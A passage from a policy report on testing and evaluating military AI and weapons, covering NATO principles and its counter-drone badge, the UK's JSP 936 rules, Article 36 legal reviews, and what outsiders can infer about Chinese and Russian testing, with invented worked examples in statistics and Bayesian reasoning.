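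An invented example shows when testing saves time. Suppose a test takes four weeks and always finds a certain fault if the weapon has it. Engineers need four weeks to fix the fault before delivery, but 30 weeks afterward, because they have to recall the weapons and retrain the crews. If the chance of the fault is $p$, testing gets a working weapon to troops sooner on average when

$$4 + 4p < 30p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{4}{26} \approx 15\%.$$

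For a minor update to a proven weapon, the chance may be well below 15%, in which case skipping the test would save time on average. For the many middle-tier programs that started with immature technology, the chance is probably higher. The calculation leaves out anyone killed during the four-week wait or by the fault itself. Those deaths can change the decision in either direction, so a navigation aid and a target selector shouldn't face the same test.

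Testing earlier can reduce the conflict. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practices of companies that bring complicated products to market quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design changes, collect users' opinions throughout, and use *digital twins*, virtual copies of a product that engineers update with data from the real one. In the example above, testers working alongside the designers might add one week to the schedule instead of four. Testing would then save time whenever the chance of a fault exceeded about 4%.

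GAO found some of these habits in the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases, but few in its policies for major and middle-tier programs, which account for most weapons spending. GAO's summary doesn't discuss AI, but the finding applies especially to models that developers retrain every month. If a policy relies on one large test near the end, the results will always be for an old version. The comparison with companies is limited because successful ones may be fast for other reasons, and their customers don't usually try to jam or deceive the product.

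CNAS gives similar advice in its work on AI. It recommends that operators work with developers early, that testers revise their measures as a system and its mission change, and that programs share validated simulations instead of each building its own. It also suggests loosening some safety rules for tests of uncrewed aircraft, because a crash wouldn't kill a pilot. Testers could then try dangerous conditions sooner.

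Independent testers are still needed. A tester who has worked beside the designers for two years knows the system well but may share their assumptions, and reports to people who want it to succeed. Early testing finds faults while they are cheap to fix, and independent testers check whether the team has overlooked or played down any. The cuts to DOT&E weakened independent testing before the Pentagon had changed its policies to require early testing.

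The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing policy, partly accepted five and rejected one. All 13 were still open in March 2026. The department-wide revision was due by the end of 2026, but the Army and Navy expected to finish theirs by the end of 2027. The Pentagon expected to need until January 2028 to revise its purchasing policies. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new AI models has applied since January 2026.

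## How NATO and other armed forces handle the same gap

America's allies also have to decide how far to trust a test, and they often fight beside each other with equipment that somebody else tested. NATO's 32 members have agreed on common principles for military AI and are building shared test ranges. But each still buys most of its weapons independently and decides for itself when they are ready.

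### NATO's principles tie testing to defined uses

In 2021, NATO adopted an AI strategy with six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle, which matters most for testing, commits NATO and its members to giving every AI application "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to testing its safety, security and robustness within those use cases throughout its life. A single test before fielding is therefore not enough, and a good result is evidence only for the defined use cases.

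How much this protects depends on how precisely the use is defined. A military could define the use of the launcher-hunting munition as "finding mobile missile launchers" or as "finding one type of launcher in open desert, by day, in clear air". The first definition would allow a commander to use the munition in a snowy forest, while the second sets limits the commander can check. Both would satisfy the wording of NATO's principle, which doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

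The principle also doesn't require tests outside the defined use, although a system may well end up there in a war. The governability principle partly makes up for this by requiring ways to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves, but this helps only if someone notices the misbehavior in time. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum goes further, at least in its wording, because its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions.

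Language models fit NATO's six principles awkwardly because the same model can do jobs as different as planning a fuel delivery and summarizing captured documents. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO recognized that newer models serve many purposes, but it kept the principles unchanged. The sensible way to apply them is to treat each job as a separate use case, so a good result on fuel planning would not count as evidence that the model can summarize captured documents.

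### What the review board can require

NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to turn the principles into procedures. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board's main task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. It began this work in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected it to finish by the end of that year.

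It did not. In November 2024, the British defense ministry said the standard was still in development. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on November 30, lists the start of the work but not its completion. NATO may have issued the standard without adding it to the timeline, but that would be odd for a document meant for companies across the alliance.

Even a finished standard would not show that a detector works in snow, because NATO planned a process standard, which covers how a team develops and manages a system, not how well the system performs. It might require the team to record the conditions in its test images, but a team that recorded "desert only" could pass. The next user would at least know that the detector had not been tested in snow, but someone would still have to test it there.

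The board has little power to make anyone do so. NATO's own agencies and commands have to comply with the standard once the board issues it, and their project leaders periodically assess their own work against the principles. Member countries can choose whether to use the board's tools. A country that fields a detector without testing it in snow may fall short of the principles it endorsed, but the board can't order a test or delay the purchase.

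The revised strategy also called for the main parts of an alliance-wide system for testing AI. NATO planned to use test centers affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for defense start-ups. In March 2024, DIANA had expanded that network from 90 centers to 182, in 28 countries. DIANA also supports other technologies, so the total doesn't show how many centers can test a learned model. NATO conceded in the strategy that it needed to know more about which skilled testers and certification services existed.

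### A badge for counter-drone systems

NATO has made more visible progress with drones. In NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), members set a goal of bringing new products into service within 24 months, with about 12 months for testing and integration. The plan also created shared "innovation ranges" and a badge for products that have been through testing. Latvia's range held its first campaign from March 9 to 13, 2026, according to NATO (2026). Estonia, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden also have ranges.

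NATO's innovation badge covers counter-drone systems whether or not they contain AI, but its tests face the same problems as tests of a learned model. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* describes a score from one to ten for each of several uses, such as protecting a convoy. Observers from the other ranges watch each test to keep scores consistent between ranges. A NATO official called the badge an assurance by a trusted party, not a certification.

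On November 5, 2026, NATO (2026) opened a marketplace for counter-drone systems. Cazalet (2026), in *Procurement in one day*, reports that it began with 16 products from five companies, matched to four uses:

- protecting a small site, such as a command post;
- protecting an area up to 3 kilometers across, such as an airbase;
- watching and protecting a 20-kilometer stretch of border;
- protecting a convoy up to 300 meters long, moving at up to 50 kilometers per hour.

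These descriptions give sizes and speeds but leave out weather, jamming and the type of drone. The detailed test procedures may include them. If they don't, a high score for convoys in Latvia in September could mislead a buyer who expects to fight in January.

A ten-point scale also suggests more precision than a short campaign can provide. Suppose a score of 8 meant stopping 80% of attacking drones, and a system stopped 24 out of 30. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%, so a system that scored 7 might be better. Testers would have to fly about 290 drones against each system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 80% from one of 70%.

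The badge applies to the exact configuration that the range tested. The official told UK Defence Journal that significant changes would reduce its validity and minor ones might not, but members were still negotiating which changes count as significant. The Pentagon has the same difficulty defining "substantially differ" in Directive 3000.09. Allison reported in *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* that the first badges were due after a test campaign in September 2026. NATO's overview from the end of November doesn't mention any awards.

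### The British rules, step by step

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, gives much more detailed instructions than NATO does. It is broader than the main American rules because it covers all AI that the ministry develops or buys for a defense purpose, including language models for personnel work, except low-risk tools such as predictive text. Suppose the British Army wanted the launcher-hunting munition.

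**Who owns the risk.** Each major organization in the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure all its AI projects have suitable checks. UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each had done so by 2025. When a system moves from its developers to the troops who will use it, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Individual risk owners judge whether the evidence is good enough. Each organization's executive board must also send one of the ministry's top civil servants an annual statement of assurance backed by auditable evidence.

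This makes it hard for anyone to claim later that the risk was someone else's responsibility. But the senior officer works for the organization that wants the munition, and JSP 936 creates no outside overseer like DOT&E.

A project's ethical risk rating determines who approves it. Projects rated critical or severe go to the same top civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. Committees that serve the whole ministry oversee major risks, and the organization itself can deal with moderate and minor ones. The ministry gives special attention to AI in weapons.

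The rating measures the risk left over when all safeguards work as intended, so it understates the risk when a safeguard works less well. Suppose the munition would attack the wrong vehicle on 2% of flights, but a detector for unfamiliar images prevents four out of five of those attacks, leaving a rate of 0.4%. If the detector prevents only one in five in snow, the rate is 1.6%, four times as high. Unfamiliar conditions can degrade the model and its safeguard together, so reviewers should ask for evidence that the safeguard works in those conditions before they let it lower the rating.

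The Army must define the munition's operating envelope, which the ministry calls its "operational design domain", and V&V must cover all of it, including its edges and realistic unusual cases. The Army must also show that the munition behaves safely when it meets inputs from outside the envelope. This requirement is stricter than NATO's wording. It could mean flying the munition over snow to see whether it breaks off, even if nobody plans to use it there.

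The developers need three separate datasets. An independent team uses the third, called verification data, to check the model, much as American testers use the independent test dataset. The ministry recommends but does not require collecting this data separately from the training data where possible, so a team could still split one month of desert photographs into three parts.

A project may also require the AI to perform at least as well overall as whatever it replaces. Like an overall score, this comparison depends on the mix of conditions in the test set. Suppose human analysts are right 80% of the time in every condition. The image model that did badly in snow would beat them on a test set with little snow, but lose to them in a snowy theater. Testers should therefore compare the AI with what it replaces separately in each condition.

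If the Army wants to move the munition from the desert to a snowy forest, it must re-examine how people will control it there and who is accountable. It also needs a new risk assessment if the change materially affects the project's scope or outputs in a way that suggests a different overall risk. If engineers retrain the model, they must test both the new behavior and the old, in case retraining has degraded the old. If they move the model to an airframe with a different camera or processor, they must analyze and address the differences.

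The ministry also requires monitoring of whether the surroundings are still within the operating envelope and whether performance is still acceptable. The first check can give a warning even when nobody knows whether the system's outputs are correct. It also covers cases where the munition stays the same but an enemy brings in heated decoys. Like Directive 3000.09, the British rules don't set an automatic response to such a change. But if a system in operation behaves outside acceptable bounds, the Army must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

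The directive is still partly an ambition. The ministry called it an "aiming point" in 2024 because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A team that can't meet a requirement may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. According to *Supporting Resources*, a guide to a research tool made with the ministry's science laboratory, the second part of JSP 936, which contains the method for assessing ethical risk, is not public. Outsiders therefore can't check what separates a "major" risk from a "moderate" one. In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a review of practical difficulties in carrying out the directive. According to PulseAugur's summary, the review points to a need for better assurance methods.

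### Legal reviews of weapons that keep changing

The British Army would also need a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article binds Britain and most other NATO members. The United States and India have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own rules. Article 36 doesn't specify who should carry out the review or what tests they need, and states don't have to publish the result.

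Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. For a rifle, the answers depend mostly on features that stay the same for decades. Whether troops can direct the munition at a military target depends on how often it mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher, so the reviewers need the testers' results, and any limits in those results also limit the legal review.

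The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a conditional answer. Lawyers could find the munition lawful over open desert and withhold approval for towns and snow. That works as long as the munition and its surroundings don't change, but engineers may retrain the model every month. If each review takes six weeks, each version will be out of date before its review ends. The Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function. It is hard to tell whether retraining does that, since the model still searches for launchers but may pick out different vehicles.

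A weapon that learns during use would be harder still, because its behavior could change between attacks without anyone issuing an update. An unmodified munition may also become much more dangerous to civilians if an enemy starts parking launchers among farm trucks, even though that change would not obviously count as adopting a "new weapon".

The lawyers could approve a range of versions in advance. They would accept any retrained model that passes an agreed set of tests, stays within the same operating envelope and attacks the same targets, and would review any other model individually. This would save time on routine updates, but it would still miss a new fault that appears only in conditions the agreed tests leave out.

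A program that only suggests targets to an analyst may influence more attacks than a munition does, but a state could decide that it isn't a weapon or a "means or method of warfare" and skip the legal review. JSP 936 reduces this risk by requiring every AI project to seek legal advice at the start and at later stages where it is relevant.

### India and Australia

India's armed forces launched a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. They resemble NATO's principles, and evaluators also have to turn them into something measurable. "Robust" could mean that a camera's software tolerates a dusty lens, or that it works equally well in the desert of Rajasthan and the snow of Ladakh, and the two meanings require very different tests.

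Australia, which is bound by Article 36, has focused more on how its controls fit together. In 2019, it told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons about a series of controls that runs from design and testing through legal review and training to evaluation after an operation. A later control can catch what an earlier one missed. For example, if tests don't cover snow, commanders can still forbid the weapon's use in snow. But the controls are not independent when the lawyers, trainers and commanders all rely on the same test report.

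### The rules compared

The table sets the American, British and NATO arrangements beside Article 36.

| Rules | Binding or advisory | Independent tester | Changed conditions | Monitoring after fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 | Binding, with waivers | Service test agency; DOT&E oversees listed programs | New senior review for a substantially different version of a covered weapon; programs set their own triggers for retesting | Required |
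| UK JSP 936 | Binding, but teams can adapt requirements they can't meet | Separate verification team; no equivalent of DOT&E | Re-examine human control; reassess risk after material changes | Required for both surroundings and performance |
| NATO principles and planned certification | Political commitment; certification voluntary for members | None required; NATO's project leaders assess themselves | Testing covers defined uses; no set trigger for retesting | Testing throughout the system's life; no set method |
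| NATO innovation badge | Voluntary | Test range, with observers from other ranges | Significant changes to the system weaken the badge | Frequency of retesting under negotiation in 2026 |
| Article 36 | Binding on parties to the protocol | None required | No explicit rule for changes after review | None required |

### Accepting another ally's tests

No NATO rule obliges one member to accept another's test results. In the 2025 action plan, members said they would try to recognize one another's certification standards faster, but only "on a voluntary basis". The badge is the most practical attempt so far, since it is supposed to let a country buy a tested product without repeating the whole evaluation.

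NATO's counter-drone marketplace lets members buy approved systems without holding another tender, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026). That shortens the purchase, but it doesn't show whether a system is safe for a particular army to use. NATO seems to expect some buyers to want their own evidence. Ruitenberg's *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool* (2026) reports that the alliance has set aside common funding for members to test systems before deciding whether to buy. The Brussels Times puts the testing fund at €3.1 million.

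One reason a country may repeat another country's test is that its own government will have to answer for it if it uses the weapon and kills the wrong people. Under JSP 936, a British officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it, whatever the ally that built it has concluded. Article 36 also applies to states that buy weapons, so a British lawyer can read the seller's legal review but must still reach a conclusion for Britain.

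Secrecy makes it harder to rely on an ally's testing. The British Ministry of Defence requires any model trained on classified data to be classified at least as highly as that data. A full test report would also list the conditions in which the system fails, which an enemy would want to know. The company that made the system may also object to sharing details of its software with the government of a possible competitor. A buyer may therefore receive a score without the evidence behind it.

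An ally that buys the counter-drone software might also connect it to a different radar or use it on hotter, rockier ground than Latvia's. Observers from other ranges can confirm that the Latvian testers followed the agreed method, but that doesn't show how the software would perform with another radar or in a place like Sicily.

Suppose a system in Latvia wrongly identifies none of 300 friendly drones as hostile, in independent trials. Its error rate there is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Italy expects 60% of its own cases to resemble the Latvian trials and the rest to involve hot, rocky hills that nobody has tested. With no evidence about the hills, the overall error rate could be as high as

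$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 100\% = 40.6\%.$$

If Italy runs 60 trials in the hills without an error, the error rate there is below about 5% and the limit on the overall rate falls to 2.6%, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. Accepting the Latvian results would save Italy 300 trials. But Italy can accept them only if Latvia shares its results for each condition, not just a score out of ten, along with the exact software version and radar settings.

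## What outsiders can learn about another state's testing

Allies can ask each other for test reports, though they sometimes get only a score. A rival has to rely on what the other side publishes, lets slip or can't hide. It has good reason to look, because an autonomous weapon that mistakes a fishing boat for a warship could start a fight that neither side wanted, and because an enemy who knows which conditions the testers left out can try to face the weapon in those conditions.

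### What the United States publishes and withholds

| Information | Public? | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Directives and manuals | Yes | Which tests and approvals a weapon should have had, but not whether it had them |
| Guidebooks | Yes | Which methods American testers know and which problems they find hard |
| DOT&E's annual reports | Online until DOT&E removed them in 2026 | Which programs had trouble, and roughly what kind |
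| Audits | Mostly | Shortages of staff, missed deadlines and gaps in monitoring |
| Budgets | Mostly | Which ranges and simulators are growing, and which programs are late |
| Contracts and requests to industry | Partly | Which tools testers lack |
| Test sets | No | Only the kinds of sample that the rules require |
| Pass marks for particular weapons | Seldom | How much error officials tolerate, if a figure leaks |
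| Failure reports | Seldom | Single weaknesses, such as Maven's trouble with snow |
| Completed senior reviews | No | Almost nothing |

Chinese readers follow the public material closely. The Pentagon issued its guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025, and by February 27 a Chinese website was offering it under a Chinese title. In *The development status of U.S. military artificial intelligence technology* (2024), Yang, Liang and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology used American strategy papers, project spending and academic publications to judge that the United States still led in top-level and original research. Those sources are good evidence of effort and talent, but they can't show whether a particular detector works in fog.

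American officials are often frank about general weaknesses. In early 2025, DOT&E acknowledged that dedicated operational tests alone are inadequate for the complexity of software and AI, and that recruiting and keeping skilled testers was getting harder. A rival could conclude that some American systems have undiscovered faults, without learning which systems or which faults. DOT&E sent its results from the F-35's operational test to Pentagon leaders and the defense committees in Congress.

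Requests to industry are more specific. A rival could infer from the MYSTIC DEPOT request of March 2026 that the Pentagon had no satisfactory shared software for testing language models, although a secret program might have had some.

A rival can also guess some of what is secret. The military's effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships is public, so Chinese officers can assume that some test sets contain their destroyers. But they can't tell whether those pictures include a destroyer in rain, seen from a low angle, with a false deckhouse.

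The Pentagon has become more secretive about its senior reviews of autonomous weapons. In March 2019, according to DefenseScoop, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through one. After the 2023 revision, officials stopped saying whether any had. One said in August 2023 that the new process had started but that the details were classified. Outsiders would learn little about how strict the reviews are from a list of approved weapons unless it also included the refusals. Ten approvals could come from ten applications, which would suggest a formality, or from forty, which would suggest a real hurdle.

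Openness can make the United States look worse than a country that publishes nothing. Hundreds of admitted problems appear in American audits and very few in Chinese official statements, partly because the United States has auditors who publish their findings.

### What Chinese documents show

China's official papers on autonomous weapons mostly state goals. A 2022 working paper, quoted by the Beijing research center Tsinghua CISS, proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones so that they are safe, reliable and controllable. A Chinese diplomat promoted "human-centered" military AI at an international summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. These statements don't specify how to test a weapon or what counts as passing, so outsiders can learn China's diplomatic position from them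 but very little about its testing.

Minnie Chan reported in the South China Morning Post that new regulations gave the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, a direct say in the design, testing and assessment of weapons. A Chinese researcher said the PLA should make the final decision because it uses the weapons. This arrangement resembles American operational testing, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside the PLA checks its conclusions, as DOT&E does for the US services.

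Outsiders mostly learn about military standards for AI indirectly. A biography published by the China Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College (CMSI, 2024) credits an engineer at China's Naval Research Academy with compiling technical requirements for the navy's uncrewed "intelligent" equipment and filling many gaps in its specifications. The biography does not indicate whether the requirements cover unfamiliar inputs or only range and battery life.

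Technical articles contain the most detail. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them, and engineers or researchers in the defense industry wrote 16. Several authors complained that China lacked standards for testing AI-enabled weapons. Some wanted standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, and others wanted dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment. They also recognized that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation.

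Chinese authors' worries about data would be familiar to an American tester. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and some authors warned that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a model trained on exercise data might behave differently in a war. Researchers at a naval academy wrote that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitized it. Other authors noted that even combat data can be hard to label because of confusion and enemy deception.

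A later study for the think tank RAND, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found that the shortage had persisted. Chinese researchers described having too little real data on underwater conditions and complex air combat, and proposed using synthetic data or algorithms that need fewer examples. The study found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines, with no concrete applications or published results.

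These two studies are fairly good evidence that many Chinese specialists considered their test data and standards inadequate when they wrote, because they were addressing colleagues who would have noticed an invented shortage. The studies are much weaker evidence that the PLA tests badly today. Bresnick warns that many of these specialists had no access to secret programs, that those who did would be unlikely to write about them, and that censorship may have removed some articles. Wang and colleagues could read only the abstracts of some papers. American researchers also publish long lists of the same problems, so such complaints would probably appear whether testing was good or bad.

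Procurement records are harder to dismiss because a buyer who misstates its needs gets the wrong product. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for software to detect faked videos and three benchmark datasets to go with it, which suggests that somebody planned to measure how well the software worked. Others set numerical requirements for surveillance cameras, including up to 97% accuracy in identifying a face seen from 60 degrees to the side and an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million.

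That last figure shows how little outsiders can learn about testing from a requirement. By the earlier rule of thumb, demonstrating such a rate would take about 30 million independent trials without an error. If the rate refers to matching a face with the wrong person, a supplier could get almost 50 million comparisons by pairing up photographs of 10,000 people. But those comparisons would not be independent, because each face would appear in thousands of them. The PLA may have run a test of that size, accepted the supplier's word, or copied the number from a brochure.

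Most of the requests involved small budgets and many allowed only three to six months, so they were probably for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found none for a major weapon, and the requests don't show which products worked or entered service. The requests are also no longer online, so outsiders may find it harder to repeat the study for later years.

Brookings (2020) concluded that nobody could assess the maturity of China's AI-enabled weapons with high confidence from public information. Experts later told Euronews reporter Desmarais (2026) that the extent of China's military AI was still unclear.

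### Thinner evidence on Russia

For Russia, the available studies are older and cover institutions more than tests. Chatham House (2021) described a network of research organizations that the defense ministry had set up to work on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the field using Russian-language public sources, and CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia Issue 25* (2021) noted that the military was testing swarms, groups of machines that coordinate with one another. A reader can conclude that Russia had people and organizations capable of running trials before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but not whether any of them could tell a general that a weapon wasn't ready.

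*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) reported that the ministry's guiding approach to developing AI for uncrewed systems was to keep a human in the loop. If Russian units follow that approach, their test results are poor evidence of what the systems would do without an operator, and Russia could remove the operator without any outsider noticing. The war in Ukraine now provides better evidence about Russian systems than these papers do, because Ukrainian engineers can examine systems that crash.

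### What can be seen without cooperation

Satellites can photograph a test range, and analysts can count flights, see which mock targets the testers built and note the season. If a rival flies a munition 40 times over mock launchers, always in summer and never with camouflage nets over the launchers, analysts have some reason to doubt that it works in snow or against camouflaged targets. They can't see how often it selected the wrong target. They also can't see indoor tests, such as American pilots' tests of the F-35 in the Maryland simulator.

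States choose which exercises to publicize, so outsiders see a selected sample. A January 2025 Global Times report by Liu described a PLA regiment using robot dogs and drones to support troops on a high plateau. Chinese state television showed an evaluation in which a drone helicopter evacuated a casualty in a simulated mission, according to ThePrint. Outsiders can learn from these accounts that the PLA tried the machines on particular tasks and in particular terrain, but not how many earlier attempts failed.

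A parade is weaker evidence still, because observers can't tell from a drone carried on a truck whether it can coordinate with others. At the Beijing parade of September 2025, state television described at least four drones as capable of stealth strikes and autonomous coordination, according to the South China Morning Post's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026).

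Admissions of difficulty are more useful. In April 2026, the PLA's newspaper described a deputy brigade commander testing uncrewed mine-clearing machines and staying late to solve problems coordinating them with crewed vehicles. Takshashila Institution's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based* interprets the story as a comment on real problems in how the PLA tests and buys equipment. That interpretation is plausible because an editor had no need to invent the difficulty, but it may also have been included to give a hard-working officer something to overcome.

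Outsiders can also learn from exports, because a foreign buyer may hold its own trials, complain in public or let a third country examine the product. The exporter can protect itself by selling a version with an older AI model or a different camera, so a weakness in the exported drone may not exist in the one its own forces fly. If outsiders found the same weakness in both, it would suggest that the exporter's tests had missed it or that its officials had accepted it.

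Outsiders learn most about a weapon's performance from combat, but they can easily draw the wrong lesson about how it was tested. When Russian jamming defeated Skydio's X2 drone in 2022, observers could infer that its requirements had not prepared it for that kind of war, but not that its testing was careless, because it may have met every requirement. A poorly tested weapon can also do well for months if the enemy happens not to use the countermeasure that would defeat it.

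How quickly a military recovers from a failure may be a better sign. Suppose an army covers its vehicles with a new type of net, and enemy drones miss them for three weeks, then start hitting them again. Someone on the other side probably noticed the failure, collected images, retrained the model and distributed it. If the drones are still missing after six months, that process may be broken. Observers would need to rule out other explanations, such as a change of pilots or a shortage of nets.

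### How much should each clue count?

Bayes' rule provides a way to compare such clues. Let $A$ mean that a rival tests adequately, in the sense that its tests would reveal major faults in the conditions where it expects to fight. Let $E$ be a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid \text{not }A)}.$$

The last fraction measures the weight of the evidence, which depends on how much more likely the evidence would be from a rival that tests adequately than from one that doesn't.

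Suppose an observer thinks a rival is as likely as not to test adequately. Suppose also that a rival that tests adequately has a 95% chance of publishing a rulebook, and one that doesn't has an 85% chance, since writing rules takes little effort and looks good. Seeing a rulebook then multiplies the odds of adequate testing by $0.95/0.85\approx1.12$, which raises its probability from 50% to only 53%.

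Suppose instead that outsiders see the rival hold a three-week trial in snow, with jamming and an opposing force. Such a trial is expensive and takes troops away from other work. If an adequate tester would hold one 60% of the time and an inadequate tester 20% of the time, the odds that the rival tests adequately triple, and the probability rises from 50% to 75%.

| Evidence | Likelihood if testing is adequate | Likelihood if it isn't | Probability of adequate testing, from 50% |
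|---|---|---|---|
| Published rulebook | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| No rulebook, from a state that usually publishes | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| No rulebook, from a secretive state | 90% | 92% | 49% |
| Costly trial observed | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| No costly trial observed | 40% | 80% | 33% |

Outsiders can learn more from a state's silence than from what it publishes, but only if that state would normally publish. If the United States stopped issuing testing rules, that would be a warning. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from the lack of a detailed Chinese manual on testing AI, because China would probably keep one secret.

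Adding up weak clues is risky because they may not be independent. Ten rulebooks may come from the same office for the same reason, and a government that publishes one for show can easily publish nine more. If each is still counted as multiplying the odds by 1.12, the ten together would appear to raise the probability to 75%, the same as the trial.

The trial's weight also depends on how hard it is to fake. If an inadequate tester could stage an equally impressive trial half the time, for example by telling the opposing force where to drive, the trial would raise the probability only to about 55%. The analyst's starting estimate matters too. One who began at 20% would reach 43% after seeing the genuine trial and might reasonably remain worried.

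All these likelihoods are invented, and nobody has a record of past rivals from which to calculate real ones. Writing them down still helps two analysts who disagree find out whether they differ about the rival or about how strongly a rulebook counts as evidence.

### Results that reassure a rival also help it

A state that wanted to prove its testing was good could publish the results. Suppose the United States announced that the launcher-hunting munition finds 84% of launchers. A rival would learn little from that number without knowing what the launchers looked like. A more convincing report would explain that the munition finds 95% of launchers in the open and 40% of those under nets, and that a fifth of the launchers in the test had nets. The rival could see from this that the testers had looked for a weakness and measured it honestly, but it would also learn that nets make its launchers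 harder to find.

A rival worried about accidents cares more about wrongful attacks than about missed launchers, so the United States could publish only its results on wrongful attacks. But those results are sensitive too. An enemy who learned that the munition sometimes attacks a certain type of bus could use such buses as decoys, or arrange a massacre for which the world would blame the United States.

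Publishing only averages isn't always safe. In an earlier example, a model scored 87% on a test set with 5% snow images and would score 54% in a theater with 60% snow. If a government published both scores and both shares of snow, a reader could let $c$ be the accuracy in clear terrain and $s$ the accuracy in snow and write

$$0.95c+0.05s=0.87,\qquad 0.40c+0.60s=0.54.$$

The only solution is $c=90\%$ and $s=30\%$. The government would have disclosed the weakness in snow without ever publishing a figure for it.

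The choice of test conditions is also a secret. A test set that consisted mostly of one class of ship at a particular port in winter would reveal part of a war plan, even if the model recognized every ship.

A group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts tried to identify information that states could release. After nearly two years of unofficial talks, they agreed on 22 practices, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes. One is for states to publish aspects of how they test military AI. A longer text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, suggests documentation standards, design policy, criteria for how rigorous a test must be and how severe an accident is, and procedures for legal review. These all describe the process rather than results for a particular weapon, so the disclosures the experts considered safest resemble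 the rulebook in the example above, which barely changed the odds.

### Does the theory of arms control fit?

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the same difficulty has blocked most arms control. In its model, one state may arm and another would like to prevent it. Without a deal, they may end up in an arms race or a war. A deal would avoid this, but its monitoring has to meet two requirements. It must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state won't try (the transparency requirement), and it can't reveal so much that the second state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement). If no level of monitoring meets both, there is no deal.

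In slightly simplified notation, monitoring deters secret cheating when

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S\;\ge\;\delta\lambda G-k.$$

Here $\tau$ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt to arm in a given period, $\lambda$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and $k$ is its cost. $G$ is what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, $S$ is the value the deal creates, which cheating puts at risk, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. With invented values of $\delta=0.95$, $\lambda=0.1$, $k=0.5$, $G=12$ and $S=1$, monitoring must detect at least 64% of attempts. If spies and satellites already detect 70%, the two states need no inspectors. If they detect 30%, and inspections can't raise that above 50% without exposing too many secrets, the deal is impossible.

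Coe and Vaynman support the argument with two historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit the building of large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, because limits on those would have required inspections. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction was therefore poor evidence that Iraq still had banned programs, and the same caution applies to a military that refuses to show its test sets.

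Much of this theory fits AI testing well. It predicts the most trouble when the monitored activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, or shares a site with other secrets. A team can test a targeting model in an ordinary office, where a visitor would see people at computers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies the wider problem of controlling technology that has both civilian and military uses.

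AI test data are in one way harder to show to inspectors without giving away secrets than the weapons Coe and Vaynman studied. Inspectors who count missiles on a base may also see a radar, but the base's owner can cover the radar with a sheet. A state can't hide the secret part of its test results this way, because the detailed list of failures that best shows its testers searched hard is also what it wants to keep secret.

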